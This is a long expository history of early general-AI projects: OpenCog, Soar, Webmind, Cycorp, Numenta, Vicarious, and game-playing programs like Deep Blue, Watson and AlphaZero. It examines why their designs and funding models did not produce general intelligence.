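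The claim that AIXI is ideal also has a problem, because the length of a program depends on which universal computer you choose. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that with a bad enough choice, AIXI can predict that any departure from some arbitrary routine will be punished forever, and so never try anything else. Even with unlimited computing power, a builder would have to give the agent sensible starting assumptions.

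### OpenCog and Hyperon

Ben Goertzel thought no single principle would be enough. He theorized that a mind contains several kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning, and that when one way of learning stalls, the mind has to draw on the others. He calls this cognitive synergy. For example, someone who can't work out by logic how to fold a map might remember watching somebody do it, or try folding it a few ways.

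*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) traces the design back to Webmind's engine in the late 1990s. Its successor, Novamente, introduced the central structure, a shared memory called the Atomspace. The Atomspace is made of nodes and links, like a diagram of a family tree, except that a link can also point to another link, so it can store statements about statements. "Sophia is a robot" can be one link, and "Tom doubts that" can be another that points to the first. The Atomspace stores programs in the same way, so one part of the system can inspect or rewrite another.

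Several processes work on this memory. One reasons with uncertain statements, another evolves small programs by varying them and keeping the better ones, and a third selects which items to focus on. In principle, if the reasoning process can't determine whether a plan will work, the program-evolving process can search for a procedure that does and store it in the Atomspace, where the reasoning process can use it.

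In 2008 the developers released much of Novamente as open-source software under the name OpenCog. It was hard to use and to scale up. Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov connected it to a neural network library, but OpenCog ran so much more slowly than the networks that the combination was inefficient. Around 2020 the team decided to rebuild it almost from scratch as Hyperon, with a new programming language named MeTTa. Goertzel had long thought that AI researchers should resist inventing languages, because some of them found 30 years later that they had spent most of their careers on it. He argued that Hyperon was different because the team already had many specific programs it wanted to write.

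The published results are thin for such a long effort. Goertzel and colleagues credit Novamente with research papers and some limited practical uses, especially in processing language and signals. They also describe a concise MeTTa implementation of an unusual set theory in which sets can contain themselves. This shows that the language is expressive, but it is little evidence about intelligence. In 2023 they described Hyperon as still in development, though they argued that simpler designs, such as the language models of the time, would not reach human-level AGI.

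It's hard to tell how much has changed since. A promotional article carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, says Hyperon was supporting pilot projects in games, bioinformatics, mathematics and social robotics by 2025. But a pilot can start long before a system does anything well. Better evidence for cognitive synergy would be a task that the combined system learns but none of its parts can learn alone, with the difference measured.

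### Why the parts were hard to combine

Wang distinguishes three ways to build a general system. You can develop the parts separately and connect them afterwards, but the theories behind them may be incompatible. You can design the whole first and then fill in the parts, but you have to know in advance where one mental function ends and the next begins. Or you can extend a single technique, but it has to be versatile enough for everything.

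Soar's history suggests how hard the last option is. In 1991 its builders strongly favored uniformity. Soar had one kind of long-term memory and one way of learning, so that it could use whatever it learned in one place everywhere else. They knew that specialized parts might be more efficient, and hoped to make up the difference by adding knowledge. By 2022 Soar had separate memories for rules, facts and past experiences, a second way of learning, based on rewards, and a module for images and space. Each addition had a good reason. For example, matching rules against a large collection of facts took too long, so Soar had to keep most facts in a separate memory.

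But every new part had to work with the old ones, and some of them don't fit together well. Chunking relies on the same reasoning always leading to the same result. The reward-based method makes some choices partly at random, so Soar can't use chunking on reasoning that depends on those choices. Soar also can't automatically learn general facts, though it stores its experiences automatically. An agent has to save a fact deliberately, and somebody generally has to write the rules that make it do so.

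A shared memory like the Atomspace solves part of this problem. Ten parts that all use different formats might need translators for 45 pairs, while a common format requires only one translator per part. But the same data can still mean different things in different parts. Suppose a reasoning program gives one plan a score of 0.8 because it will probably work, and a learning program gives another plan 0.8 because it did well in a simulation. These scores measure different things, so a third program that picks the plan with the higher score will often choose badly. Somebody has to adjust the programs to each other, and may have to do it again whenever one of them is improved.

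The same difficulty arises within a single concept. *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* (2018) argues that Soar doesn't specify how typical knowledge about something should interact with other knowledge that may conflict with it. A whale looks like a typical fish but meets the definition of a mammal. People switch between these ways of classifying without much trouble, but a program needs a rule for when to use each.

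### How could anyone tell whether a half-built mind was improving?

A chess programmer who adds a new part can run a few hundred games to see whether the program wins more often, but the builder of a general mind usually has no comparable test. A robot that reasons well but can't recognize a cup will fail to make coffee, and so will a robot that can do neither. An architecture that lacks one essential part may therefore score the same as one that will never work, and the builder of a failing system can always blame the parts that don't exist yet.

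Newell proposed a rule for competing theories of the mind: "Anything you can do, I can do." Each new theory would first have to explain everything the earlier ones could. The rule was sensible, but it depends on people agreeing about what counts as a match. In 1990 Newell gave Soar a "yes" for learning from its environment. In 2022 Laird applied a stricter standard and gave it only a "partial", even though Soar had gained several ways of learning since then.

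Laird also noticed that his checklist recorded whether an ability existed but not how broad it was. Researchers would demonstrate planning or language on a few tasks and then count the ability as achieved. He admitted that a harsher judge might lower many of his "yes" ratings to "partial". Wang makes the same complaint about AGI projects in general and sees no consensus on how to measure intelligence.

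Hutter and Legg devised an exact measure of intelligence, but it was no help because nobody can calculate it. Cog's builders compared the robot with an infant. An infant who can follow a face and grab a toy will be talking in a year or two, but there was no reason to expect that of Cog without a redesign.

Laird's remark about bootstrapping suggests that a better measure might have been how much help a system needs from people to learn each new task, and whether it needs less as it learns more. Rosie improved on GPS by this standard, since a few sentences could replace a good deal of programming. But it still needed a teacher for every task and couldn't learn new abstract concepts on its own.

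## What happened to companies that tried to fund real AI by selling products?

Hyperon descends from the software of Webmind Inc., Ben Goertzel's company, which went bankrupt. Webmind planned to build a thinking machine and pay for it by selling simpler products, but the company closed on April 2, 2001, with the machine unfinished. Cycorp, Peter Voss's companies, Numenta and Vicarious also had to find a way to pay for research that might take decades.

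Webmind's plan is appealing because a general mind should contain many useful parts. But a customer with one job in mind usually does better with a narrow program. If a bank's program for sorting news stories can also learn to talk and set its own goals, the bank gains nothing and has to buy more hardware. So engineers have a good reason to leave most of the general system out of the product, and building the product takes time away from the general system.

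### A mind made of agents

Goertzel (2001) dates the company's incorporation, under the name Intelligenesis, to August 1997. *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), which he wrote a week after the company closed, is the fullest account of what followed.

Goertzel had worked out his theory of how minds work while he was an academic. It describes a mind as a large population of small programs, or agents, that act fairly independently. The agents recognize patterns in one another and create new agents, and larger patterns of thought emerge from this activity. The theory ruled out some designs but didn't specify one that would work. A 1994 prototype used up the computer's memory and did little else.

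A version begun in 1997 did better and found some correlations between news and movements in financial markets. But running it across many computers was harder than the team had expected, and a small collection of agents was not enough. Goertzel concluded that a really smart system would need billions of agents.

The team put more work into specialized agents and grouped them into modules for reasoning, language, evolutionary learning, and goals and feelings. If the system had processed many articles that mentioned both droughts and wheat prices, some agents would detect the loose association, and the reasoning agents would use it to guide what they examined. An evolutionary process might combine the two ideas into a new concept, something like "crop failure", and the reasoning agents would evaluate whether it was useful.

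During 1999 Goertzel thought real intelligence was very close. But as the agents grew more complex, they strained the code so much that the team decided to rewrite the core from scratch. Cassio Pennachin and his engineers in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, did most of the rewrite in the fall of 1999 and early 2000. Pennachin had joined in 1998 as a 21-year-old student who offered to work free for a month. At one point the Brazilian office had 60 of the company's 130 staff.

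Language was the biggest obstacle. The team first tried to have the system learn it from patterns in texts, which didn't work very well. (Much larger neural networks later succeeded with a similar idea.) The team then added databases of grammatical rules written by linguists, but Goertzel thought this was acceptable only if the system could revise the rules through its own experience.

So the team designed "Baby Webmind", which would learn by interacting with people in a simple simulated world of files, directories and financial data. Goertzel expected it to understand human life by analogy. If you told it about moving to a new house, it would compare this with moving a file to another directory. This part of the system wasn't working yet when the company closed.

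### Version 0.5

At the start of 2001 the team finished version 0.5 of the Webmind AI Engine, the first version to run all the modules together across many machines. It had more than 750,000 lines of Java code, millions of nodes and billions of links. But it was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to start teaching it seriously, and its behavior depended on hundreds of parameters that affected one another.

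A parameter is a number that somebody has to set, such as how speculative the system's inferences should be. Suppose there were 200 parameters, each with ten reasonable values. Tuning them one at a time would take 2,000 experiments. If an experiment that should last an hour takes 300 hours, running them all on one copy of the system would take 68 years. The resulting settings might still be poor, because the best value for one parameter depends on the others.

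One of the Brazilian engineers had just rewritten the most important parts of the engine's thought process in about 5,000 lines of C, and Goertzel expected design changes to make the system faster by several orders of magnitude. He described the thinking machine as three-quarters finished. He may well have been right that the team could fix the speed, but that would only have let them begin the experiments that might show whether the engine could learn.

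### The products

Lisa Pazer, a Webmind co-founder who had worked as a Wall Street analyst, came up with the idea for the company's first product. She had watched one group of analysts crunch numbers in one room while another group discussed the news in the next, and she wanted software that could do both. The product, called the Market Predictor, combined concepts from news stories with a numerical forecast. At first it used the AI Engine to analyze the text, but the engineers later realized they could build a simpler system for this, without the overhead of the full engine.

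The founders had expected people to beg for a better way to predict the markets, but hardly anyone believed Webmind had one. Goertzel blamed the many frauds in the business and the many clever people who fool themselves. In its statement on the coming bankruptcy, Webmind reported that the predictor was running a small hedge fund and had made a healthy profit during the recent market turmoil. The buyers' caution was reasonable, because this was the company's own account and, even if accurate, a short run of good results is weak evidence of skill.

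In early 1999 the company also tried using the Market Predictor to find the best messages on financial message boards. This worked badly because messages that help predict a share price may not be worth reading, such as a hundred that say "Microsoft sucks". The team therefore used other methods to build the Webmind Classification System, which sorted documents into categories such as optimistic and pessimistic comments about a company. The system contained some of the engine's code but didn't need the engine itself.

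Later the engineers found a way to use the engine indirectly, which they called rule exportation. The engine read a set of documents and listed relationships between words and concepts, rather like a very detailed thesaurus. A much lighter program then used the list to index documents for search or classification. This was a sensible way around the engine's slowness, but it gave customers the results of just one fairly narrow ability.

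Goertzel puts the Classification System's accuracy at 98 percent and that of competing products at 40 to 60 percent. These are again the company's own figures, and he doesn't describe the test behind them. Accuracy depends heavily on the documents and categories, since it is much easier to tell sports from medicine than sarcasm from praise. The product had a few customers, including the US office of a large Swiss bank and a company that sold daily reports on what people wrote online about businesses.

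The journalist John Rogers reported that Webmind offered financial firms a single system for document retrieval, data mining, data modeling, knowledge management and financial analytics. A buyer who needed only one of these would still have had to find out how well the system did it.

### How the money ran out

Webmind was close to bankruptcy for much of its life. In early 1998, Pazer's family provided enough seed money for a few months. An article in the *Wall Street Journal* brought in some wealthy readers, and a friend's loan covered the gap until a small Chicago venture capital firm invested in early 1999. More than once, the money reached the bank a couple of hours before the paychecks had to go out.

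Few of these investors understood the research. A partner at the Chicago firm told people that Webmind was "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see", because its investors would be rich if it succeeded and could say they had been in on a really interesting swindle if it failed.

In April 1999, Intelligenesis appointed Andy Siciliano, a former head of foreign exchange at the bank UBS, as chief executive (Intelligenesis, 1999). Siciliano and his associates then paid the company's bills for some time. In the summer of 2000, the company also made a deal with an overseas media firm, which was going to invest and help sell the software in its country.

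But the internet boom was ending. Most of the dot-com companies that had shown interest in Webmind's products were laying off staff, and bigger customers were putting off decisions. After eight months of negotiations, the media firm suddenly withdrew while arranging the bank transfer. Siciliano's friends offered more money, but much of it fell through too because one investor was caught up in a minor scandal. By then Webmind's debts were scaring off new investors.

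Unlike the New York staff, most of the Brazilian staff couldn't see what was coming. They were still working long hours on the engine and the search product when they learned by email that it was their last day. Webmind noted that its Market Predictor had anticipated the downturn, but this didn't help the company raise money.

### Was marketing the problem?

Goertzel partly blamed bad luck, but he thought the biggest lesson was "it's the marketing, stupid". The company had no attractive, easily sold product, and for a long time its scientists gave each customer weeks or months of free help using the software. The engine contained dozens of capabilities that the products didn't use, and Goertzel thought a better process would have got more of them to market. He also wished he had raised enough money at the start to last five years, as companies that design new chips sometimes do.

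Bad luck explains when Webmind closed better than why it closed, because a company that needs a rescue every few months will eventually fail to get one. Goertzel acknowledges that the lost investment would only have given Webmind a fighting chance.

He is probably also right that poor marketing explains the weak sales, but it is a much worse explanation for the lack of a thinking machine. Better salespeople would have sold more copies of products that used only a few pieces of the engine. Charging for consulting would have brought in revenue, but it would also have kept the scientists busy with customers' data.

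The unused capabilities are harder to judge. In the same essay, Goertzel writes that version 0.5 was too slow and needed too many machines to be used in most kinds of products. So research transferred poorly to products at least partly because of the engine's technical state, and a better process could have helped only to a limited degree.

Two more years would almost certainly not have been enough for Webmind to succeed. Five years of funding from early 1998 would have lasted until early 2003, and Webmind had scheduled the engine for completion in mid-2002. But by Goertzel's own account, the team had thought it was almost there in 1999 and again at the end of 2000. His comparison with chip companies also weakens his case, because he describes them as starting from a well-understood overall design, while nobody had shown that Webmind's design could learn. Webmind's descendant, Hyperon, was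 still in development in 2023.

It's also unclear whether the founders would have taken the money. In early 1999 their venture capitalists wanted to invest more than the founders would accept, because they thought the company needed a bigger reserve. The founders were optimistic about their revenue and about raising more money later.

Goertzel compares the situation to a team of engineers who have built the world's first rocket and run out of money just before putting on the nosecone. The people who knew the system best felt this way, and several dozen believed it enough to keep working without pay. But a more accurate comparison would be a rocket whose engine produces less than a hundredth of the thrust it needs and has hundreds of valves that nobody knows how to set.

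Outsiders also tended to see these companies' difficulties as business problems. IMD's *Building a worldwide brain* (2000), a business-school case about a firm very like Webmind, covers whether the firm should sell directly or through partners, and how to balance founders against professional managers. These decisions mattered, but getting them right would not have made the engine learn.

Goertzel's next plan put more separation between selling products and building real AI. In *Cognitive Bioscience*, Goertzel (2001) proposed a company that would sell software for analyzing gene and protein data. He asked for donations to a separate Real AI Institute because some of the work toward real AI didn't fit into a biotech startup.

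### Cycorp and the cost of contracts

Goertzel pointed to Cycorp as proof that a company could survive slow progress. He thought Cycorp had achieved little in 17 years and admitted he wasn't sure how it had stayed funded.

The MCC consortium funded Lenat's project for its first ten years and asked the team only to report once or twice a year. After the project became a company, its money came mainly from contracts. MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005) dates the first substantial government contract to 1996 and attributes about half of the revenue since then to US government agencies. The rest came from companies. Much of the work was building "semantic maps", which let a user search several databases with one query. If one database lists "staff" and another "employees", the map records that these mean the same thing.

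Cycorp had other sources of money. Hiltzik (2001), in *Birth of a Thinking Machine*, reported that the project's backers included the Defense Department, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline and Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, and that it had used about $50 million and 500 person-years by June 2001. Cycorp then had 65 staff, including about 20 philosophers. Its chief executive, Dwight Lodge, wanted it to become "the Intel of intelligent software", with Cyc inside a range of other companies' applications.

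That would have been a good business for a general system, since Cycorp could have sold the same knowledge over and over. But it was still mostly selling services in 2005, when it had 54 employees besides Lenat. He had kept the company profitable and free of debt. Its employees owned all the stock, so no outside investor could make it change its approach or shut it down for being slow, as most venture capitalists would have done.

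The contracts also diverted work from Cyc's long-term aim. Lenat admitted to MIT Technology Review that perhaps only half of the money Cycorp brought in helped advance that aim, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the waste. If he was right, Cycorp was paying 54 people but getting the work of about 27 toward its goal. He thought a much larger Cyc might one day underlie countless applications, but the magazine warned that this could easily take another two decades.

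Cycorp tried again to reach a wider market in 2016, through a company named Lucid. According to MIT Technology Review, Lucid was working with banks on detecting insider trading. In one case Cyc found from an organizational chart that two people had once sat next to each other, inferred that they knew each other, and flagged a possible leak. Lenat had hoped this kind of ordinary knowledge would be useful everywhere. But for each customer, people still had to interview experts, read documents and add what they learned to Cyc.

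Cycorp's survival shows that a company can fund this sort of research for decades if it can already do something customers want. But customers were paying for better databases, so the company's survival isn't evidence that the research was working, and Cyc never began to learn mostly by itself.

### Peter Voss's separate tracks

Voss tried to keep customers from steering the research. In his 2002 chapter, he planned a series of small working prototypes to demonstrate general intelligence, and put performance problems that mattered only for commercial use on separate development tracks. The prototypes would first sense, act and learn at roughly the level of an animal, and language, abstract thought and formal logic would come later.

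Voss expected a very large market once the core existed, because it could be adapted to a new job by plugging in new sensors and controls and training it, without most of the usual programming. He also believed the computers of 2002 were already good enough. His plan to sell to this market depended on finishing the core first, since an incomplete version had few obvious customers.

Voss's company Adaptive AI worked on this design in the early 2000s. He later founded Aigo, which sells conversational assistants to businesses. Its product depends on language, which the original plan had postponed. Little public information exists about how much either company raised or earned. Voss left some details of the algorithms out of his chapter because they were proprietary, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how far the design got.

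### Numenta

Jeff Hawkins, who created the Palm Pilot, started Numenta in 2005 with Donna Dubinsky and the researcher Dileep George. Hawkins thought the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, works in much the same way everywhere, so anyone who understood one small part would have a general method of learning. Numenta began with his theory that the brain stores sequences and uses them to predict what comes next. For example, if you hear part of a song, the rest plays in your head.

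The team took almost four years to turn this into a working algorithm. VentureBeat's *After nine years of research, Numenta finally has apps* (2014) describes the first product, Grok, which monitored computer servers for signs of trouble. It learned the normal patterns in their data, predicted the next values and raised an alert when the data differed too much from the prediction. Dubinsky conceded that the first product had taken longer than they had expected.

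Grok used Numenta's main algorithm, so it was closer to the research than most of Webmind's products. But the algorithm modeled only part of one layer of cells, with 1,000 to 5,000 neurons. Dubinsky regarded server monitoring as just an example of what the technology could do. The company chose it partly because Amazon's servers delivered data in a convenient form, as a stream that arrived every five minutes. Many other potential customers kept their data in large databases, which didn't suit the algorithm.

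By 2018 Numenta had refocused on research and was licensing its technology to others. In a company podcast (Numenta, 2018), Dubinsky said it was "pretty difficult" to pursue a scientific and a commercial mission together, and that they still didn't know the best way to sell the work. She thought venture capitalists were interested only in incremental ideas. The founders had wanted a for-profit company mainly because they expected it to attract outside developers, as the Palm Pilot had.

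In the same conversation, Dubinsky described mainstream AI as a brute-force approach that applied more computing power and data to old kinds of algorithms. Numenta later built a business helping that kind of AI run more efficiently. Semafor's *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard* reports that Numenta earned revenue by working with Intel and others to sell machine-learning services. Other sources funded the brain research. The Gates Foundation's *Thousand Brains Project* (2024) records a two-year grant of $2,690,496 for an AI platform based on Hawkins's newer theory, with applications in global health.

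In January 2025 Numenta moved its brain research to a nonprofit, also named the Thousand Brains Project, with an executive director and seven full-time employees. Numenta kept the business of speeding up transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. It promised not to enforce its patents against anyone who used the nonprofit's approach.

### Vicarious

George left Numenta and co-founded Vicarious with Scott Phoenix in 2010. Vicarious had the kind of backing that Goertzel wished for. By January 2015, it had $70 million from investors such as Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk (Fortune, 2015). Its founders imagined robots cleaning up the Fukushima reactor or building infrastructure on Mars. The investors seemed willing to wait. ZDNet's *The ghost in the machine* describes Vicarious as a company that might take 15 or 20 years to launch a proper product and wasn't registered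 as a for-profit.

Phoenix told High (2016), in *Vicarious Is The AI Company That Includes Zuckerberg, Bezos, Musk, And Thiel*, that artificial general intelligence would bring the most value in the long run, but that there would be plenty in the meantime. Vicarious's website sets out a path from industrial applications to AI for robots, then general-purpose robots, and finally human-level AI. The company compares itself there with Amazon, which started with a bookstore and ended up selling everything.

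The comparison with Amazon is a bit too convenient. Amazon could reuse the warehouses, website and customers from its book business when it started selling other goods. Engineers who build a robot to pack boxes may learn a lot about gripping and seeing objects, but much of their work is specific to that job.

Vicarious was about ten years old when it revealed its first customer. It rented out robots for jobs such as kitting (collecting several items into one package) and stacking goods on pallets. Vicarious' *Case Studies* reports that the robots packed more than 500,000 kits for the cosmetics chain Sephora and cut the packing company's kitting costs by 25 percent. These are the company's own figures, but they describe a plausible and useful product.

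In April 2022 Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, bought the business. Phoenix and most of the engineers and business staff joined Intrinsic, while George and a smaller team of researchers went to DeepMind. Clark (2022), in *Import AI 293*, thought this was a slightly strange way to acquire a lab that had spent most of a decade trying to build superintelligence. The deal makes more sense if the robotics and research work had already become separate. George describes the robotics side as a business that merged with Intrinsic, and the research side as a team that joined DeepMind to speed up progress toward AGI.

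Alphabet didn't disclose the price, so it's hard to say how the investors did. They had put in about $250 million, according to *Alphabet-owned robotics software company Intrinsic joins Google* (Szkutak, 2026).

### What the five companies have in common

| Company | Main sources of money | Products | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webmind | Family, private investors, venture capital | Market prediction, text classification, search | Closed in 2001 with its engine unfinished |
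| Cycorp | Contracts, about half of revenue from the US government | Database integration, licenses for Cyc | Survived for decades, but Cyc never learned mostly by itself |
| Adaptive AI and Aigo | Little public information | Conversational assistants | Went from animal-level prototypes to business assistants |
| Numenta | Licenses, machine-learning services, a $2.7 million grant | Server monitoring, then faster transformers | Moved its brain research to a nonprofit in 2025 |
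| Vicarious | About $250 million from investors | Robots for packing and stacking | Sold in 2022, with business and research going to different buyers within Alphabet |

Most of this evidence comes from founders and their companies, who had reasons to protect their reputations or attract investors. Their statements are most convincing when they are embarrassing, as when Goertzel admits his engine was too slow to teach, or Lenat admits half his funding didn't help. They are much less convincing about how well the products worked. Founders are also likely to blame sales or investors before they blame a design they have spent years on.

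The clearest pattern across the five companies is that their products did little to advance their research toward a general system. Webmind's customers used pieces of its engine. Cycorp's customers paid for a lot of work that Cyc didn't need. Numenta's first product did use its central algorithm, but its later business was making other people's models run faster. None of the five reached the point where selling a product mostly meant teaching an existing general system a new job.

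Research and business also tended to separate. Voss planned for this from the start, and Goertzel, Hawkins and George all ended up with some version of it. Cycorp, the exception, kept both in one company for decades, and Lenat's 50 percent is a rough estimate of what it lost by doing so.

Some lessons rest on a single company. Webmind is the only example of a withdrawn investment ending a project overnight, and Cycorp is the only example of contracts keeping one going for decades. Only Vicarious had a quarter of a billion dollars from patient investors. It also had about twice the five years that Goertzel had wanted, and it still hadn't built a general system. Vicarious had a different design, so this doesn't prove that Webmind would have failed with the same money, but it makes a shortage of money look like a weaker explanation for Webmind's failure.

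The pressure to sell products only partly explains why these companies failed to build general-purpose AI. Cyc spent ten years at MCC under very little of that pressure, and Numenta worked for nine years before releasing its product Grok. DeepMind and OpenAI later found backers who would pay for years of research before there was much to sell, but they also had methods that kept improving as they spent more. In February 2026, Intrinsic joined Google as a distinct group, and it plans to use Google's Gemini models in its robotics software.

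## Why did programs that beat human champions not become general?

While small companies were looking for money to build general minds, much richer ones built programs that beat the world's best players at difficult games. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and IBM's Watson defeated two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, then built a program that learned to play Atari video games, followed by AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

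The programs that beat human champions got their skill from knowledge that people had built in for one task, or from a huge amount of practice at one task, and neither was much use for anything else. Their wins looked like progress toward general intelligence because a person who plays chess like Kasparov can also hold a conversation and make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue looked ahead through possible moves and replies, scored the positions it reached, and assumed each side would choose its best move. Suppose one move guarantees an even position, scored 0, and the program then finds a reply to a second move that wins its queen, scored −9. The opponent would play that reply or a better one, so the second move is worth −9 at most, and the program can reject it without checking other replies. This shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, works for many two-player games, and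 programmers had used it for decades.

Most of the rest was specific to chess. IBM's engineers put 480 custom chips into a supercomputer, which examined about 200 million positions per second. Each chip had circuits that listed the legal moves and others that scored positions. The engineers wanted the scoring to cover every consideration in the chess books, plus others for the known weaknesses of chess computers.

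To play checkers, they would have needed a new list of considerations and either new chips or much slower software. Go would have been far harder because, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the game is so subtle that nobody found successful rules of thumb for it.

Deep Blue made up for poorer judgment with enormous speed, which was more or less the kind of trick that Newell and his colleagues had worried about in 1958. Its victory therefore revealed very little about the abilities that a grandmaster also uses outside chess.

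### Watson

*Jeopardy!* looked like a better test of breadth. Its clues can be about almost anything and often contain puns, and players lose money for wrong answers. AI experts called Watson's victory even more extraordinary than Deep Blue's, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*.

IBM couldn't prepare a table of facts for every subject. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, counted 2,500 different types of answer in a sample of 20,000 clues, and Watson could look up the answer directly in a database for fewer than 2 percent of clues. For the others, it worked roughly as follows:

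1. Analyze the clue to find out what kind of thing it asks for.
2. Search a stored library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and books, and collect several hundred candidate answers.
3. Use quick tests to cut these to about 100.
4. Search again for passages that mention each candidate along with the words of the clue.
5. Rate this evidence with more than 50 separate scoring programs.
6. Combine the ratings into one level of confidence, using weights learned from old clues with known answers, and press the buzzer if the confidence is high enough.

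For a clue about who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974, Watson found a passage stating that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. A scorer that counts matching words rates "Ford" and "Nixon" about equally, but one that compares grammar identifies Nixon as the one pardoned. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's two best candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau. A scorer that checks dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

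This design carried over to other questions better than one might expect. The team tried it on questions from TREC, a series of evaluations for search systems. These questions were much simpler in form than *Jeopardy!* clues, and in 2008 Watson got about 35 percent of them right without any changes. The team then spent a few weeks adding parts from older TREC programs and retraining the weights on TREC questions, and accuracy rose above 60 percent. When they repeated the experiment in 2010, the unadapted system scored 51 percent and the adapted one 67, so work done mainly for the quiz show had also improved Watson's performance on TREC questions.

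Both tasks, though, consist of short factual questions whose answers somebody has already written down. In *AdaptWatson*, Ferrucci and Brown (2012) warned that adapting Watson to a new field "requires inventing new technologies". Researchers would have to find out why the system was failing, think of a new algorithm and test it. This work was the most expensive part of adaptation, but they expected its cost to fall as the collection of algorithms grew.

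### Watson goes into medicine

IBM's most prominent attempt to adapt Watson was in cancer care. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012 and announced that it was using Watson in its "mission to eradicate cancer" (MD Anderson, 2013). The product, the Oncology Expert Advisor, was supposed to read patients' records, suggest treatments and match patients with clinical trials.

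A quiz clue is a sentence or two long, but a patient's record may contain years of notes by many people, full of abbreviations and mistakes. Lynda Chin, who led the project, thought Watson was a powerful technology, but she told the health news site STAT that "teaching a machine to read a record is a lot harder than anyone thought". Scientific American published STAT's 2017 investigation as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*.

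Chin's team also had too little data. IBM had many thousands of quiz show clues with agreed answers, but the cancer project had correct answers for only about 1,000 patients. Chin said that even 10,000 lung cancer patients would not be many for discovering which kinds of patients respond to which drugs.

Medical questions also needed a different kind of reasoning. To answer questions that describe a patient and ask for the most likely diagnosis or best treatment, IBM researchers built another system, WatsonPaths, on top of Watson. Barborak, Buchanan and colleagues explain that it divides the description into separate facts, sends Watson smaller questions about them and combines the results. This significantly improved accuracy on practice questions for medical tests. But WatsonPaths was the kind of invention that Ferrucci and Brown had expected each new field to require.

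MD Anderson spent $62.1 million on the Advisor over four years and never put it into clinical use. The hospital had switched to a new patient records system, and nobody had updated the Advisor to work with it, so the Advisor's data was out of date (McCallion, 2017, *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project*). OncLive's *IBM Seeks Niche for Watson for Oncology* dates the cancellation to 2016, while Scientific American dates it to February 2017, when an audit of the project became news.

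The project's cost is weak evidence about the technology. According to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017), the auditors found that the project had skirted the university's purchasing rules, but explicitly declined to judge how well the system worked. IBM called the research a success and said MD Anderson could probably have deployed it. Chin's account of the records and the shortage of data is more informative, since better management would not have fixed those problems.

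IBM developed a separate product, Watson for Oncology, with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Its treatment recommendations came entirely from the hospital's doctors. In one session on bladder cancer, three doctors and five IBM engineers went through types of patient and decided which treatments Watson should show as recommended, as an alternative or as not recommended. The program searched the medical literature only for supporting material. This is very close to how people built expert systems in the 1980s, and it was about as slow, taking almost six years to cover seven types of cancer.

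*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* reviews 26 studies of Watson, in which it agreed with hospitals' own teams of doctors in 23 to 96 percent of cases. Agreement was often lower where patients had limited access to the recommended treatments, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences between New York and the rest of the world rather than mistakes by Watson. But even high agreement shows only that Watson could repeat what doctors already did.

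In January 2022 the investment firm Francisco Partners announced that it would buy health data and software from IBM's Watson Health business (Francisco Partners, 2022). The companies didn't disclose the price, but *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm* (Ridley, 2022) gives a reported figure of more than $1 billion. IBM kept the core Watson technology. Francisco Partners was buying products such as medical databases and imaging software rather than a system that could learn a new profession.

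### One method for many games

DeepMind wanted its programs to learn what IBM's engineers had built in by hand. Its Atari player of 2015 was a neural network that received the pixels on the screen and estimated, for each possible joystick action, how many points would follow. Suppose it estimates 5 points for moving left. It moves left and immediately gets 1 point, and its best estimate from the new screen is 6. That makes 7, so training adjusts the weights to move the first estimate from 5 toward 7. As a formula, the target for each estimate is

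$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the points just received, $s'$ is the new screen, $Q(s', a')$ is the network's estimate for taking action $a'$ there, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count for less. The program also stored its past moves and kept training on random samples of them.

DeepMind used the same design and settings for 49 games. Programmers had described the river puzzle to the General Problem Solver, but nobody had to describe the games to DeepMind's program, which needed only the screen, the controls and the score. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, on about 38 days of play, and a network trained on one game had not learned to play any other.

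AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning from records of human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, and in 2017 AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Given a position, AlphaZero's network estimated which moves were promising and who would win. A search used these estimates to decide which lines of play to explore. After each game, training adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had favored and the game's result. A better network improved the search, which then produced better training examples.

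This learned judgment replaced much of the calculation. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second and beat Stockfish, the leading conventional program, which examined 70 million. DeepMind had also removed a shortcut that suits only Go, where, unlike in chess, rotating the board doesn't change how good a position is for either player. Without this shortcut, AlphaZero still played Go slightly better than AlphaGo Zero. *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong.

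AlphaZero's generality covered three board games, each with two players, no hidden information and a clear winner. DeepMind also gave it the rules, which its search needed to work out which moves were legal and what position each would produce. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. If the rules of chess changed, engineers could enter the new rules and retrain AlphaZero, whereas Deep Blue would need a redesign.

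### Breakout with the paddle moved

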